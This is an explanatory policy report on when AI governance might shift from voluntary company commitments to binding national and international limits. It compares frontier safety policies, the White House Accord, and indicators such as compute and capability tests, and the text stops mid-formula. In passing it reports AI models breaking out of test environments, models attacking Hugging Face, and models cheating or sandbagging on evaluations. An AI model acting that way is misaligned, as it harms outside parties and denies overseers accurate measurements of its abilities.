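# Triggers for Moving AI Governance from Voluntary Commitments to Binding International Limits

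## What does it mean to switch from voluntary to binding AI rules?

Limits on the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) can be voluntary or binding. A voluntary commitment is a public promise to limit or safeguard AI development, which no authority can enforce. A binding limit is a legal obligation under national law or a treaty, with consequences for breach. As of December 2026, most limits on the most capable systems, called frontier models, are voluntary. A company may promise to test a new model before release, or to withhold it if it proves too useful to someone making a biological weapon, but it can later drop that promise. Switching to binding rules means that the company is no longer free to do so.

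A commentary in Fortune (2026) pointed out that company leaders have said publicly that they cannot govern AI alone. This does not settle when binding rules should replace voluntary ones, or what evidence would justify the switch. One popular proposal is to agree on that evidence in advance.

### Promises, laws and treaties

In July 2023, a group of AI companies made pledges to the White House, including internal and external security testing of models before release. Commentators at NYU Stern noted then that nothing would happen to a company that did not comply. The pledges were to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Tech Policy Press' *How Tech Companies Can Make Recent AI Commitments Count* said such regulations might take a long time in the United States, and they have. At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, companies went further and promised to publish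 safety frameworks focused on severe risks, but they kept the right to change their approach if they explained the change publicly.

National law differs in that a regulator or court can punish a breach, but some national rules are much easier to undo than others. President Trump rescinded President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI within hours of taking office in January 2025. A statute is harder to undo because a legislature has to repeal it. Neither an order nor a statute has much effect on a foreign laboratory unless it wants to sell in the country that made the rule.

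A treaty binds states, which must then bind their own companies. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union signed the first "legally binding" AI treaty in September 2024, as Roth reported in *US, EU, UK, and others sign legally enforceable AI treaty*. Its parties commit to principles on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It does not limit how capable AI systems may be, so its existence is weak evidence that binding limits on development are close.

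The switch can happen in stages. One company can set limits on itself, one country can write its companies' existing practice into law, and several countries can then adopt the same rule. OpenAI proposed something like the second step in June 2026. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes the company's plan as a "reverse federalism", in which Congress would base federal law on recent and pending state laws. For the international step, Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends that the G7 governments accept the companies' offer to help write standards, include government and civil society in the drafting, and make the standards enforceable.

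Early stages are easier to reach, but they leave some competitors free to continue. A company that stops alone loses ground to its rivals, and a country that stops its companies worries about falling behind other countries. According to an analysis in Just Security, Trump pulled a draft order on reviewing frontier models hours before the signing ceremony in May 2026, over concerns that it could slow American firms racing China.

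### The parts of a trigger

A trigger is an advance agreement that something will change when certain evidence appears. It needs an indicator (a quantity or event that people track as evidence of risk), a threshold (the value at which something is supposed to change) and a consequence. It also needs somebody to judge whether the indicator has reached the threshold.

Here is an invented example. Three countries worry about AI research automation, the use of AI systems to do the work of developing better AI systems. They fear that past some point the systems will improve faster than anyone can check them, and they sign a treaty with these terms:

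| Part | In the invented treaty |
|---|---|
| Indicator | How many of 100 research tasks, each a month's work for a human expert, a company's best system completes without help |
| Threshold | 50 tasks |
| Judge | A panel of nine assessors, three from each country, deciding by majority |
| Consequence | All three countries halt new training runs above an agreed size for six months |

Each row is there to prevent a particular problem. Without the threshold, the countries would argue again over every new score. Without the panel, each country would judge its own companies' systems. The panel might rely on embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access to an AI company. Their access matters because a company that dislikes the consequence has a reason to show the panel a weaker system than its best one. Without a consequence, the countries would measure the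 danger but have no agreement to act on it. The United States has come close to doing that. In June 2026 the administration issued an executive order on AI security and then a national security memorandum. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, reads them as a turn towards caution. The analysis in Just Security credits the order with laying the groundwork for a government benchmark that can measure when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold in cybersecurity, but faults the administration for declining to make the review binding.

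Suppose the best system completes 20 tasks on 1 January, the number doubles every four months, and the real danger begins at 80. The system passes the threshold of 50 around 10 June and reaches 80 on 1 September. If the panel needs two and a half months to test and vote, it announces the crossing in late August, when the score is already about 77. Those two and a half months are the detection delay, the time between a threshold being crossed and observers concluding that it has been. The lead time, the time between a warning and the harm it warns of, is about a week.

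A tripwire is a threshold set below the dangerous level to leave time for a response. The threshold of 50 was already a tripwire, but a poor one. With a threshold of 25, the panel would have made its announcement in late April, leaving a little over four months to respond. Each halving of the threshold adds one doubling period to the time available. But a lower threshold also means weaker evidence that danger is coming, and makes it easier for a government that wants to carry on to call the alarm false.

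The consequence could be a halt, or it could be pacing, which means deliberately delaying the date at which developers reach a given level of capability. The agreement does not have to be law. Anyone can make an if-then commitment, which is a promise to take a stated measure if a stated capability or event appears. The idea took shape in 2023, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), whose author helped develop it and encouraged companies to adopt it voluntarily. Several companies now publish such commitments for their most capable models in documents called frontier safety policies. According to the commentary in Fortune, the common weakness of these policies is that each company sets its own thresholds.

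### The Collingridge dilemma

The difficulty of deciding when to regulate a technology is older than modern AI. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the problem its standard form in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, society can change its course easily, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say which change to make. By the time the effects are plain, industries, habits and investments have grown up around the technology, and changing course has become slow and expensive. In one of his examples, a British royal commission in the early years of the car took the most serious problem to be dust from untarred roads, because dust was the problem its members could see.

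Collingridge did not think better forecasting would solve this. He advised decision-makers to prefer choices they could easily correct later, and to keep looking for signs of error after choosing.

A trigger is one way to act on that advice. The parties decide early, while agreement is easier to reach, and the decision takes effect only when the evidence arrives. This may move the dilemma rather than escape it, because the parties can't write a trigger without knowing what to measure, and early on they don't know, just as a royal commission writing a trigger would have set a threshold for dust.

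A second problem is that the consequence must still be feasible when the trigger is met. A signature from years earlier may make it harder to refuse, but it does not lower the cost of halting an industry on which a large part of the economy has come to depend.

### The White House Accord

The main American arrangement in December 2026 is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that President Trump and leaders of six companies signed on 29 September. The companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which later White House statements list as SpaceX. In the accord's name, "super intelligence" just means AI, as Hiscott and Hendrycks explain in *AISN #83* (2026), although in AI research the word usually means a system far more capable than any human. Trump signed an executive order the same day to replace the term "AI" with "super intelligence"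 in government use, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents as the start of an "era of super intelligence".

The text itself has the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Quotations in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) set out four layers of control for each company:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and must keep models from hacking into other systems.
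2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any faults.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and oversees repairs.

Recent disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI prompted the words about hacking. All three had reported cases of models reaching systems outside their test environments, as Mascellino recounts in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).

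Trump called the accord "morally binding", but The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) points out that it states no consequences for a company that ignores it. The signatories wrote that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", but they gave no indicator, threshold or date that would show when to do so.

The accord also set no deadlines, but a government task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, has since added some. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force had begun work by mid-October, with a 120-day time limit and an instruction to the companies to report incidents. On 3 December it met the six companies and agreed the dates listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).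 By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. Companies "will aim" to hold the board committee's meeting by the same January date, according to a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors have no deadline for completing any of their work.

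In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (Brookings Institution, 2026), Tom Wheeler objects that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. This leaves three parts of a trigger weak or missing. The accord provides three sets of judges, but the company employs the first, hires the second and seats the third on its board. The accord sets no threshold, and the only consequence of a bad finding is that the company should fix the problem.

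Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, is more favourable. Londoño (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the framework "in many ways a positive step" and sees a path towards a standard of self-regulation, but finds that other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that Clayton may let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. This view has some merit even for people who want binding limits, because auditors, reporting lines and written standards take time to build, and a later law could use them.

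How much weight that deserves depends on whether a law will follow, and the signs are mixed. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the accord only "a start", whereas the Trump adviser David Sacks treated the job as done. Trump still opposes federal legislation and Congress is at an impasse, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The January standards will be a small test of Wheeler's criticism, which will lose some of its force if they name capability levels at which a company must do something specific and the companies publish them.

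### Binding rules that already exist

Some AI rules are already binding. In the European Union, the AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and companies can follow a code of practice to show that they comply. Article 51 presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the developer must then assess and reduce that risk. Fines under Article 101 can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. In the United States, the binding rules come from the states. *The Myth of Inevitability* (Rubenstein, 2026) argues that, unless Congress acts, states have a political opening and a moral duty to protect their citizens. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15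 days. New York's RAISE Act does much the same from 1 January 2027, with a 72-hour reporting limit and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). Illinois will add yearly independent audits from 2028 (law firm Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026). The state laws mostly require disclosure, so a developer that publishes its framework and reports its incidents on time can go on building.

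### The United States and China

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have so far only talked about AI, though their talks have become more specific. In May 2026 Trump said that he and President Xi Jinping had discussed "possibly working together for guardrails" on AI, including on biological, nuclear and cyber risks. The quotation comes from *President Trump’s AI Leadership is winning support* (Salvador, 2026), an advocacy piece that presents the conversation as a major step towards agreements. After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026).

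The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese account mentioned keeping AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks includes that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026).

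An incident channel is worth having because it lets each government pass evidence to the other, but it does not commit either to act on that evidence. People who want more from the two governments disagree about the next step. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China Can Cooperate to Reduce Urgent AI Risks*, would limit the dialogue to practical, technical exchange rather than treat it as an arms control negotiation. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, think AI companies' own warnings already call for urgent work on international law.

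## What have AI companies promised to do when a threshold is reached?

Most of the promises are if-then commitments. Holden Karnofsky, who later joined the AI company Anthropic, described how these should work in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. If a model has a particular dangerous capability, the company must not deploy it, or in some cases even store it, until a set of protections is ready.

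His main example concerns chemical and biological weapons. The commitment applies if a model could advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The company may then offer the model only in ways that reliably prevent people from getting such advice from it. It must also store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, where terrorists are very unlikely to steal them, because anyone who has the weights can undo the model's training to refuse. A company that can't meet these conditions should not deploy or keep the model. In practice, it would have to pause development when a model seemed close to this capability.

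Deciding whether a model has the capability is hard. The ideal experiment, which nobody can run, would have novices try to make a real weapon with basic equipment, some using the model and some working without it. Testers can set harmless tasks that resemble the hardest steps, but mostly they ask the model questions that are much easier than the real work. A model that fails these questions is probably safe, but passing them doesn't settle whether it is dangerous. Karnofsky notes that companies can allow for this uncertainty by starting the protections early, as with a tripwire.

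He thought people who disagree about the risk could both sign without settling their argument first. Someone who expects such a model next year expects protections then, while someone who thinks it will never exist expects to pay for little more than some testing.

A sceptic's doubt that the capability will arrive is a good reason to expect him to sign, but a weaker reason to expect him to comply. He signs because he thinks the promise will require little of him. If the capability does arrive, the promise will require more, and he will have strong reason to reopen the terms. Karnofsky hoped that by then companies would have tried out the commitments in practice and regulators could enforce them.

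### What companies signed in Seoul

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company promised to publish a policy by the next summit, in France, naming the thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable without further protection. It also agreed to explain how it would keep risks below those thresholds and what it would do if a model reached them. If no protection was good enough, it would not develop or deploy the model at all.

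The text made no exception for a company whose rivals were less careful, but the companies had the right to change their approach later and so could add one.

### Three policies compared

The main documents are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2024, revised 2025).

| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (2024, revised 2025) |
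|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Help with known chemical or biological weapons; help with new ones; AI systems placed to commit serious sabotage; automated research | "High" and "Critical" levels in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement | "Critical capability levels" in areas that include biology, cybersecurity and AI research |
| What follows | A company plan for each threshold, and stricter recommendations for the whole industry | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development, and a halt until OpenAI has specified them | Security and deployment measures, which the 2024 version left the company to choose case by case |
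| Who decides | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group | Internal councils |
| If rivals do less | No promise to follow the stricter recommendations alone | May lower its safeguards, on conditions | May not adopt the measures in full |

OpenAI's text uses the word "halt" most plainly. Google's 2024 text also mentioned putting development on hold if safeguards were late, but the Carnegie Endowment paper shows that the company could instead add further protocols, such as more precise early-warning tests.

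Anthropic's threshold for AI research automation can be met in two ways. The first is that its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that AI progress doubles in speed, automation is a plausible cause of much of the doubling, and the trend looks likely to speed up further. Doubling means two years of ordinary progress in one, so if models ordinarily grow ninefold in effective scale each year, the doubled rate is 81-fold (nine times nine). The new rate must be double both what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models.

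OpenAI set its Critical level for self-improvement much higher, so models should reach Anthropic's threshold well before OpenAI's. A model reaches the Critical level by being a superhuman research scientist, or by producing a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running. OpenAI promised to halt development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic's company plan requires much less, which makes a low threshold easier to set. It consists of ambitious security research, comprehensive logging of its AI development, deeper tests of its models' behaviour and reports that outsiders review.

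At all three companies, insiders make the decision. OpenAI's leaders can reject the advisory group's recommendation, though a committee of the board oversees them. If Anthropic's argument for going ahead depends heavily on rivals being just as risky, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that elects most of the board, must both approve the risk report.

### The exceptions for rivals

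OpenAI's exception is the narrowest. It may lower its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable protection. It must then announce the change publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and stay more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind was vaguer in its 2025 revision, writing that its adoption of the measures may depend on whether others in the field adopt similar ones.

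Anthropic promises to delay development in only two situations, both involving a model that crosses its automated research threshold. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model is already careful, it will wait until it is equally careful.

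Suppose instead that three companies are about equally advanced and one of them is careless. Anthropic has no clear lead and not every competitor is careful, so neither promise applies. Yet this is the kind of race that most worries people who want limits. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider pausing" in other situations too, but gives no test for when it would do so.

### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

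Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, was simpler. It defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on laboratory biosafety levels, and tied each to a set of protections. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment, whatever its competitors did, if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level.

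Anthropic kept that promise in its policy for more than two years while loosening related rules. In October 2024 it stopped specifying its tests in advance and instead required a general argument that a model was far enough from a threshold. It extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six. It also dropped a rule that tests should leave a sixfold safety buffer, because it did not think the science could support such a precise number.

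At the same time, Anthropic admitted several lapses, including finishing one round of tests three days late and running others without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. The lapses were small, but the company lengthened the interval between tests partly in response to the missed deadline. Anthropic said quarterly deadlines had made its teams test often at the expense of testing well, which is plausible. In March 2025 it also dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models that needed the level below.

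The larger change came in February 2026, when Anthropic published version 3.0 of its policy, which dropped the unconditional promise to pause. Two weeks earlier, on 10 February, it had concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research, but said that this was becoming harder to rule out confidently and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like.

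Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. The main reason given in the policy is a collective action problem. If one developer pauses while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic wrote that this had "not yet arisen" but was likely enough to prepare for, so by its own account it removed the promise before keeping it had put the company at a disadvantage.

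Anthropic later revised its definition of the threshold. In April 2026 it clarified that it meant a doubling of AI progress, not of researchers' productivity, which is easier to double. In July it added that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if AI tools were making that progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been. It reasoned that other factors might still hold progress back and prevent runaway acceleration. This fits the threshold's purpose, which is to identify runaway acceleration. It also means that AI could take over most of the research without the company meeting this part of the threshold, as long as overall progress did not speed up. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold has been hard to define.

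### Anthropic turns on its ASL-3 protections

The first big test of an if-then commitment came on 22 May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company said it had not determined whether the model crossed its threshold for help with weapons. It turned on the Level 3 protections because it could no longer rule this out, as it had for every earlier model. The protections included filters for dangerous questions and answers about weapons, limits on how fast data can leave the company's systems, and more than 100 other security controls.

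This is close to what Karnofsky described. Anthropic applied the protections at release because it suspected, but had not proved, that they were needed, and it still promises to maintain or improve them. But eight days before the release, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. The company argued that the danger came from large numbers of users getting past the model's refusals, not from the few employees who might be able to steal the model. That argument is reasonable for biological weapons, but it would have been more convincing if Anthropic had made it a year earlier.

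### OpenAI reaches "Critical"

OpenAI faced a higher-stakes test in August 2026. Its framework required a halt at the Critical level until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards, and it had not specified any. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic's post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out this gap in 2025. The company had said it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. In May 2026, it still described the framework as the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026).

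On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, an upcoming model. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company said it was pausing only the internal work with Astra that did not yet meet new, stricter security rules.

Eleven days later, OpenAI also disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributed both decisions to the Astra results, rapid progress in the company's research and a separate incident in which its models had attacked another company, Hugging Face. The company reported large costs and delays, and estimated that its new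 monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity being monitored. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that it was also rewriting the framework. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model was Critical, the first the company had placed at that level, and described the safeguards for releasing it.

Whether this counts as the promised halt depends on how one reads the promise. OpenAI did stop valuable work before it was sure that Astra had crossed the threshold. But the halt was to last only "until we have specified" the safeguards, which OpenAI itself specifies. It wrote the rules while the model was already running, and each piece of work could resume once it met them. In July 2026, an outsider could not have said what would end a halt in August, though the main purpose of an if-then commitment is to settle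 such questions in advance.

### Anthropic declares a threshold met

Anthropic made its own declaration in an unusual place, the S-1 filing that an American company submits before selling shares to the public. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared three versions of the passage:

- On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its development until afterwards, and said it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.
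- On 2 November it added that it had already missed such an acceleration once in this way, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
- On 10 November it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, and not on what it had observed in current ones.

The day before the last version, Anthropic had published an assessment that put its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, below the threshold, though with some uncertainty. The two statements are compatible because the policy lets Anthropic count a doubling it expects as well as one it observes.

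There is a good case for counting expectations, because by the time test results show a faster trend, the research behind it is already finished. But expectations give outsiders little to check. Zinner notes that in the filing Anthropic does not identify the future models or say how much acceleration it expects from them, or when. He also found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages, so investors reading the filing were the first to hear.

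Meeting the threshold triggers the security research, logging, tests and outside review in the company's plan, but not a delay. Anthropic's promise to delay when it is in the lead would need clear evidence that no competitor is close to a similar system, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written in September that AI was starting to speed up its own development across the industry. Under the policy before February 2026, the company would have had to show that its protections were adequate or stop. In November it was still "evaluating the implications", according to the filing.

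### Amodei's plan and the six-week delay

Anthropic did slow down soon afterwards, for reasons that Amodei had started to set out in the autumn. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable, so that work on safety can keep up. He cited the acceleration, which he dated to roughly that summer, and the attack on Hugging Face. He did not mean a stop to training. His plan has three steps:

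1. Each frontier company takes in embedded evaluators, who check that it keeps its commitments. Anthropic committed to this on its own.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult without government help, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

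The first step is the only promise that Anthropic can keep by itself, and it provides information about a slowdown without causing one. Any slowdown would come from the other two steps, which depend on governments and competitors. Amodei thought that one or two extra years before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, although he saw little sense in slowing down in 2023.

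On 30 November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlining legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems without human involvement), and pacing. He still called a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead, but added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible.

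He also announced steps that Anthropic was taking without waiting for a law. It postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks, to January 2027. It paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the aim was to keep safety and security measures in step with development. The company will also wait 14 days, as an experiment, before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Of the three steps, the 14-day wait comes closest to an if-then commitment, because anyone who knows when a model is ready can work out when the wait ends.

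The six-week delay is short compared with the year or two that Amodei wanted. Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research, so it may make up some of the lost time when the large run starts. Its rivals have not agreed to wait. The delay is probably useful mainly for the security and alignment work Anthropic does in those weeks, and as an example to others.

More commitments may follow. Anthropic's October roadmap included a policy framework on the pace of AI development, due by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

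### Did the promises work?

The promises worked when reaching a threshold required the company to do engineering work. Anthropic built its filters and security controls, and OpenAI rebuilt much of its research environment at real expense. The promises also helped before any model reached a threshold. Anthropic has said that its safety and security teams had to hire heavily to be ready for ASL-3. GovAI also credits these company frameworks with laying a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the European Union, which was one of Karnofsky's aims for them.

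The companies' record is worse where the promised consequence was a halt with no end date. Anthropic withdrew its unconditional promise two weeks after reporting that it was struggling to show it was below the threshold. OpenAI did not specify the conditions for ending a halt until it needed them. A handful of cases at two companies can't prove that the burden of halting was the reason, and Anthropic's November delay is evidence against the most cynical reading, because the company accepted a burden that its policy did not impose.

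Anthropic's stated reason is a serious one, because a company that stops alone may well achieve nothing except falling behind. But this was just as true in 2023, when Anthropic had competitors and made the promise anyway. By 2026 the threshold was much closer. The company had also learned that its tests could not give the clear answers it had hoped for. That is a better justification, though it explains vaguer thresholds more easily than a weaker promise about what to do when they are reached.

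If the problem is that no company can risk stopping alone, the solution is a rule that binds all of them. A law with speed limits would apply to Anthropic even if it later stopped agreeing with them. Anthropic supports binding rules, and thinks the best arrangement is probably for third parties to govern all relevant frontier developers and decide whether their safety arguments are good enough. Its lobbying is therefore a fair test of its sincerity, and the early evidence is unimpressive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judges the company's leaked draft bill not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. Amodei's five principles came a month later and are more demanding, at least on paper.

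## Which measurements of AI capability and speed could serve as triggers?

Anthropic and OpenAI first tightened their protections without being sure that their models had crossed the threshold. A company can act on a suspicion because it doesn't need anyone else to agree, but rival governments need an indicator that all of them accept, including the government whose companies would have to stop.

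A good indicator would pass five tests:

- It moves before the harm, early enough to allow a response.
- Rivals can observe it, or at least check a company's figures.
- The same value means the same thing at every company.
- A company can't easily change the number without changing the risk.
- A known mechanism connects it to a particular harm.

These tests conflict. Deaths from a weapon designed with AI would be tied to harm as closely as possible, but they would come too late. The size of a company's data centres is visible years ahead, but plenty of large data centres do nothing dangerous. The four main families of measurement fall somewhere in between:

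| | Early? | Visible to rivals? | Comparable? | Hard to game? | Tied to harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, before the model exists | Partly | Mostly | Fairly | Loosely |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Usually | Only with access to the model | If everyone runs the same test | No | Closely |
| AI research automation | Yes, for some measures | Only from inside | Poorly | No | Closely |
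| Human ability to monitor models | Probably | Only from inside | Poorly | No | Closely |

The ratings are rough, but the measurement that rivals can mostly observe is only loosely related to danger, and the closely related ones are available only inside the companies.

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The best-known threshold based on it is the EU's, set at 10^25 operations. A company plans a large training run months ahead, so it knows the figure before the model exists. The run needs thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, which gives other governments some chance of noticing it.

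Compute thresholds become outdated because the same number of operations produces a better model every year. Patel and Han (2026) measured this at a small scale in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They trained different combinations of published model designs and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, and compared the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given result 12-fold, and better designs 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, they come to about 44-fold in six years, or a little less than a doubling every year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^25 operations today would take about 3 × 10^24 in two years, well under the EU's threshold. The largest runs in the experiment used a millionth of the compute at that threshold, so the rate for frontier models may be quite different.

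Frontier companies already get strong models from fairly modest training runs. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, wrote in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year had each taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and often far fewer. These included models that advanced the frontier, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). California's SB 53 sets its frontier-model threshold at 10^26 operations, but it also counts later training such as fine-tuning. A treaty that applied the same threshold to single runs would miss some of the world's strongest models.

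The AI Act lets the European Commission amend its compute threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. To keep the threshold up to date, the Commission would need to know how fast efficiency is rising at companies that treat this as a trade secret. Each reduction would also cover more small developers whose models pose little risk. Efficiency gains may also account for much of the recent acceleration, according to a personal comment by an employee of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026).

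Compute remains a sensible way to choose which models to examine. But using compute to trigger a halt would be unfair and probably ineffective, because it could stop a wasteful developer while a more efficient one continued with a better model.

### Tests for dangerous capabilities

Capability tests measure potential harm much more directly. If a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, the danger is clear. But a company that wants to avoid a halt can lower its model's score by giving the model poor tools or too few attempts.

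Testing conditions may affect whether a measure shows acceleration, even when nobody is cheating. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, looked for an acceleration on four measures of capability. Progress on three of them sped up around the time that reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, came into use. Progress on the fourth, based on programming tasks called WeirdML V2, did not, possibly because the tasks allow only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training had not focused on. Under a treaty, each government could argue for whichever measure suited it.

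The level at which a threshold sits is also uncertain. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model has an even chance of completing. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated it to allow for uncertainty in how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or about 1.2 doublings. If horizons double every four months, as scores did in the invented treaty earlier, the date when models cross a fixed threshold would be uncertain by about five months either way. A threshold on the growth rate would be more reliable, but it would not measure how dangerous current models are.

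A model may also underperform on purpose. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it had an AI system review the model's written reasoning for signs of this. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) concluded that deliberate underperformance was unlikely, although the review found many cases of cheating. OpenAI helped by answering a checklist of questions about whether the results could be misleading. A company facing a compulsory halt would have less reason to cooperate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

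### How much of the research AI does

Measures of AI research automation are meant to detect a feedback loop, which Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, describes in *Updates from METR report* (2026). More capable models do more of the research, which increases the total research effort and leads to still more capable models. The key question is whether the loop is strong enough to keep accelerating even with a fixed amount of compute.

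It is possible to measure the loop at several points. Anthropic has published figures on how much of its AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how it allocates its compute, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. AI's share of the work is an early signal, but it is easy to misread as a measure of speed. Suppose AI takes over a fraction *s* of the work and does it *k* times as fast, while people do the rest at their old pace. If nothing else holds the research up, it becomes faster by a factor of

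1 / (1 − *s* + *s*/*k*)

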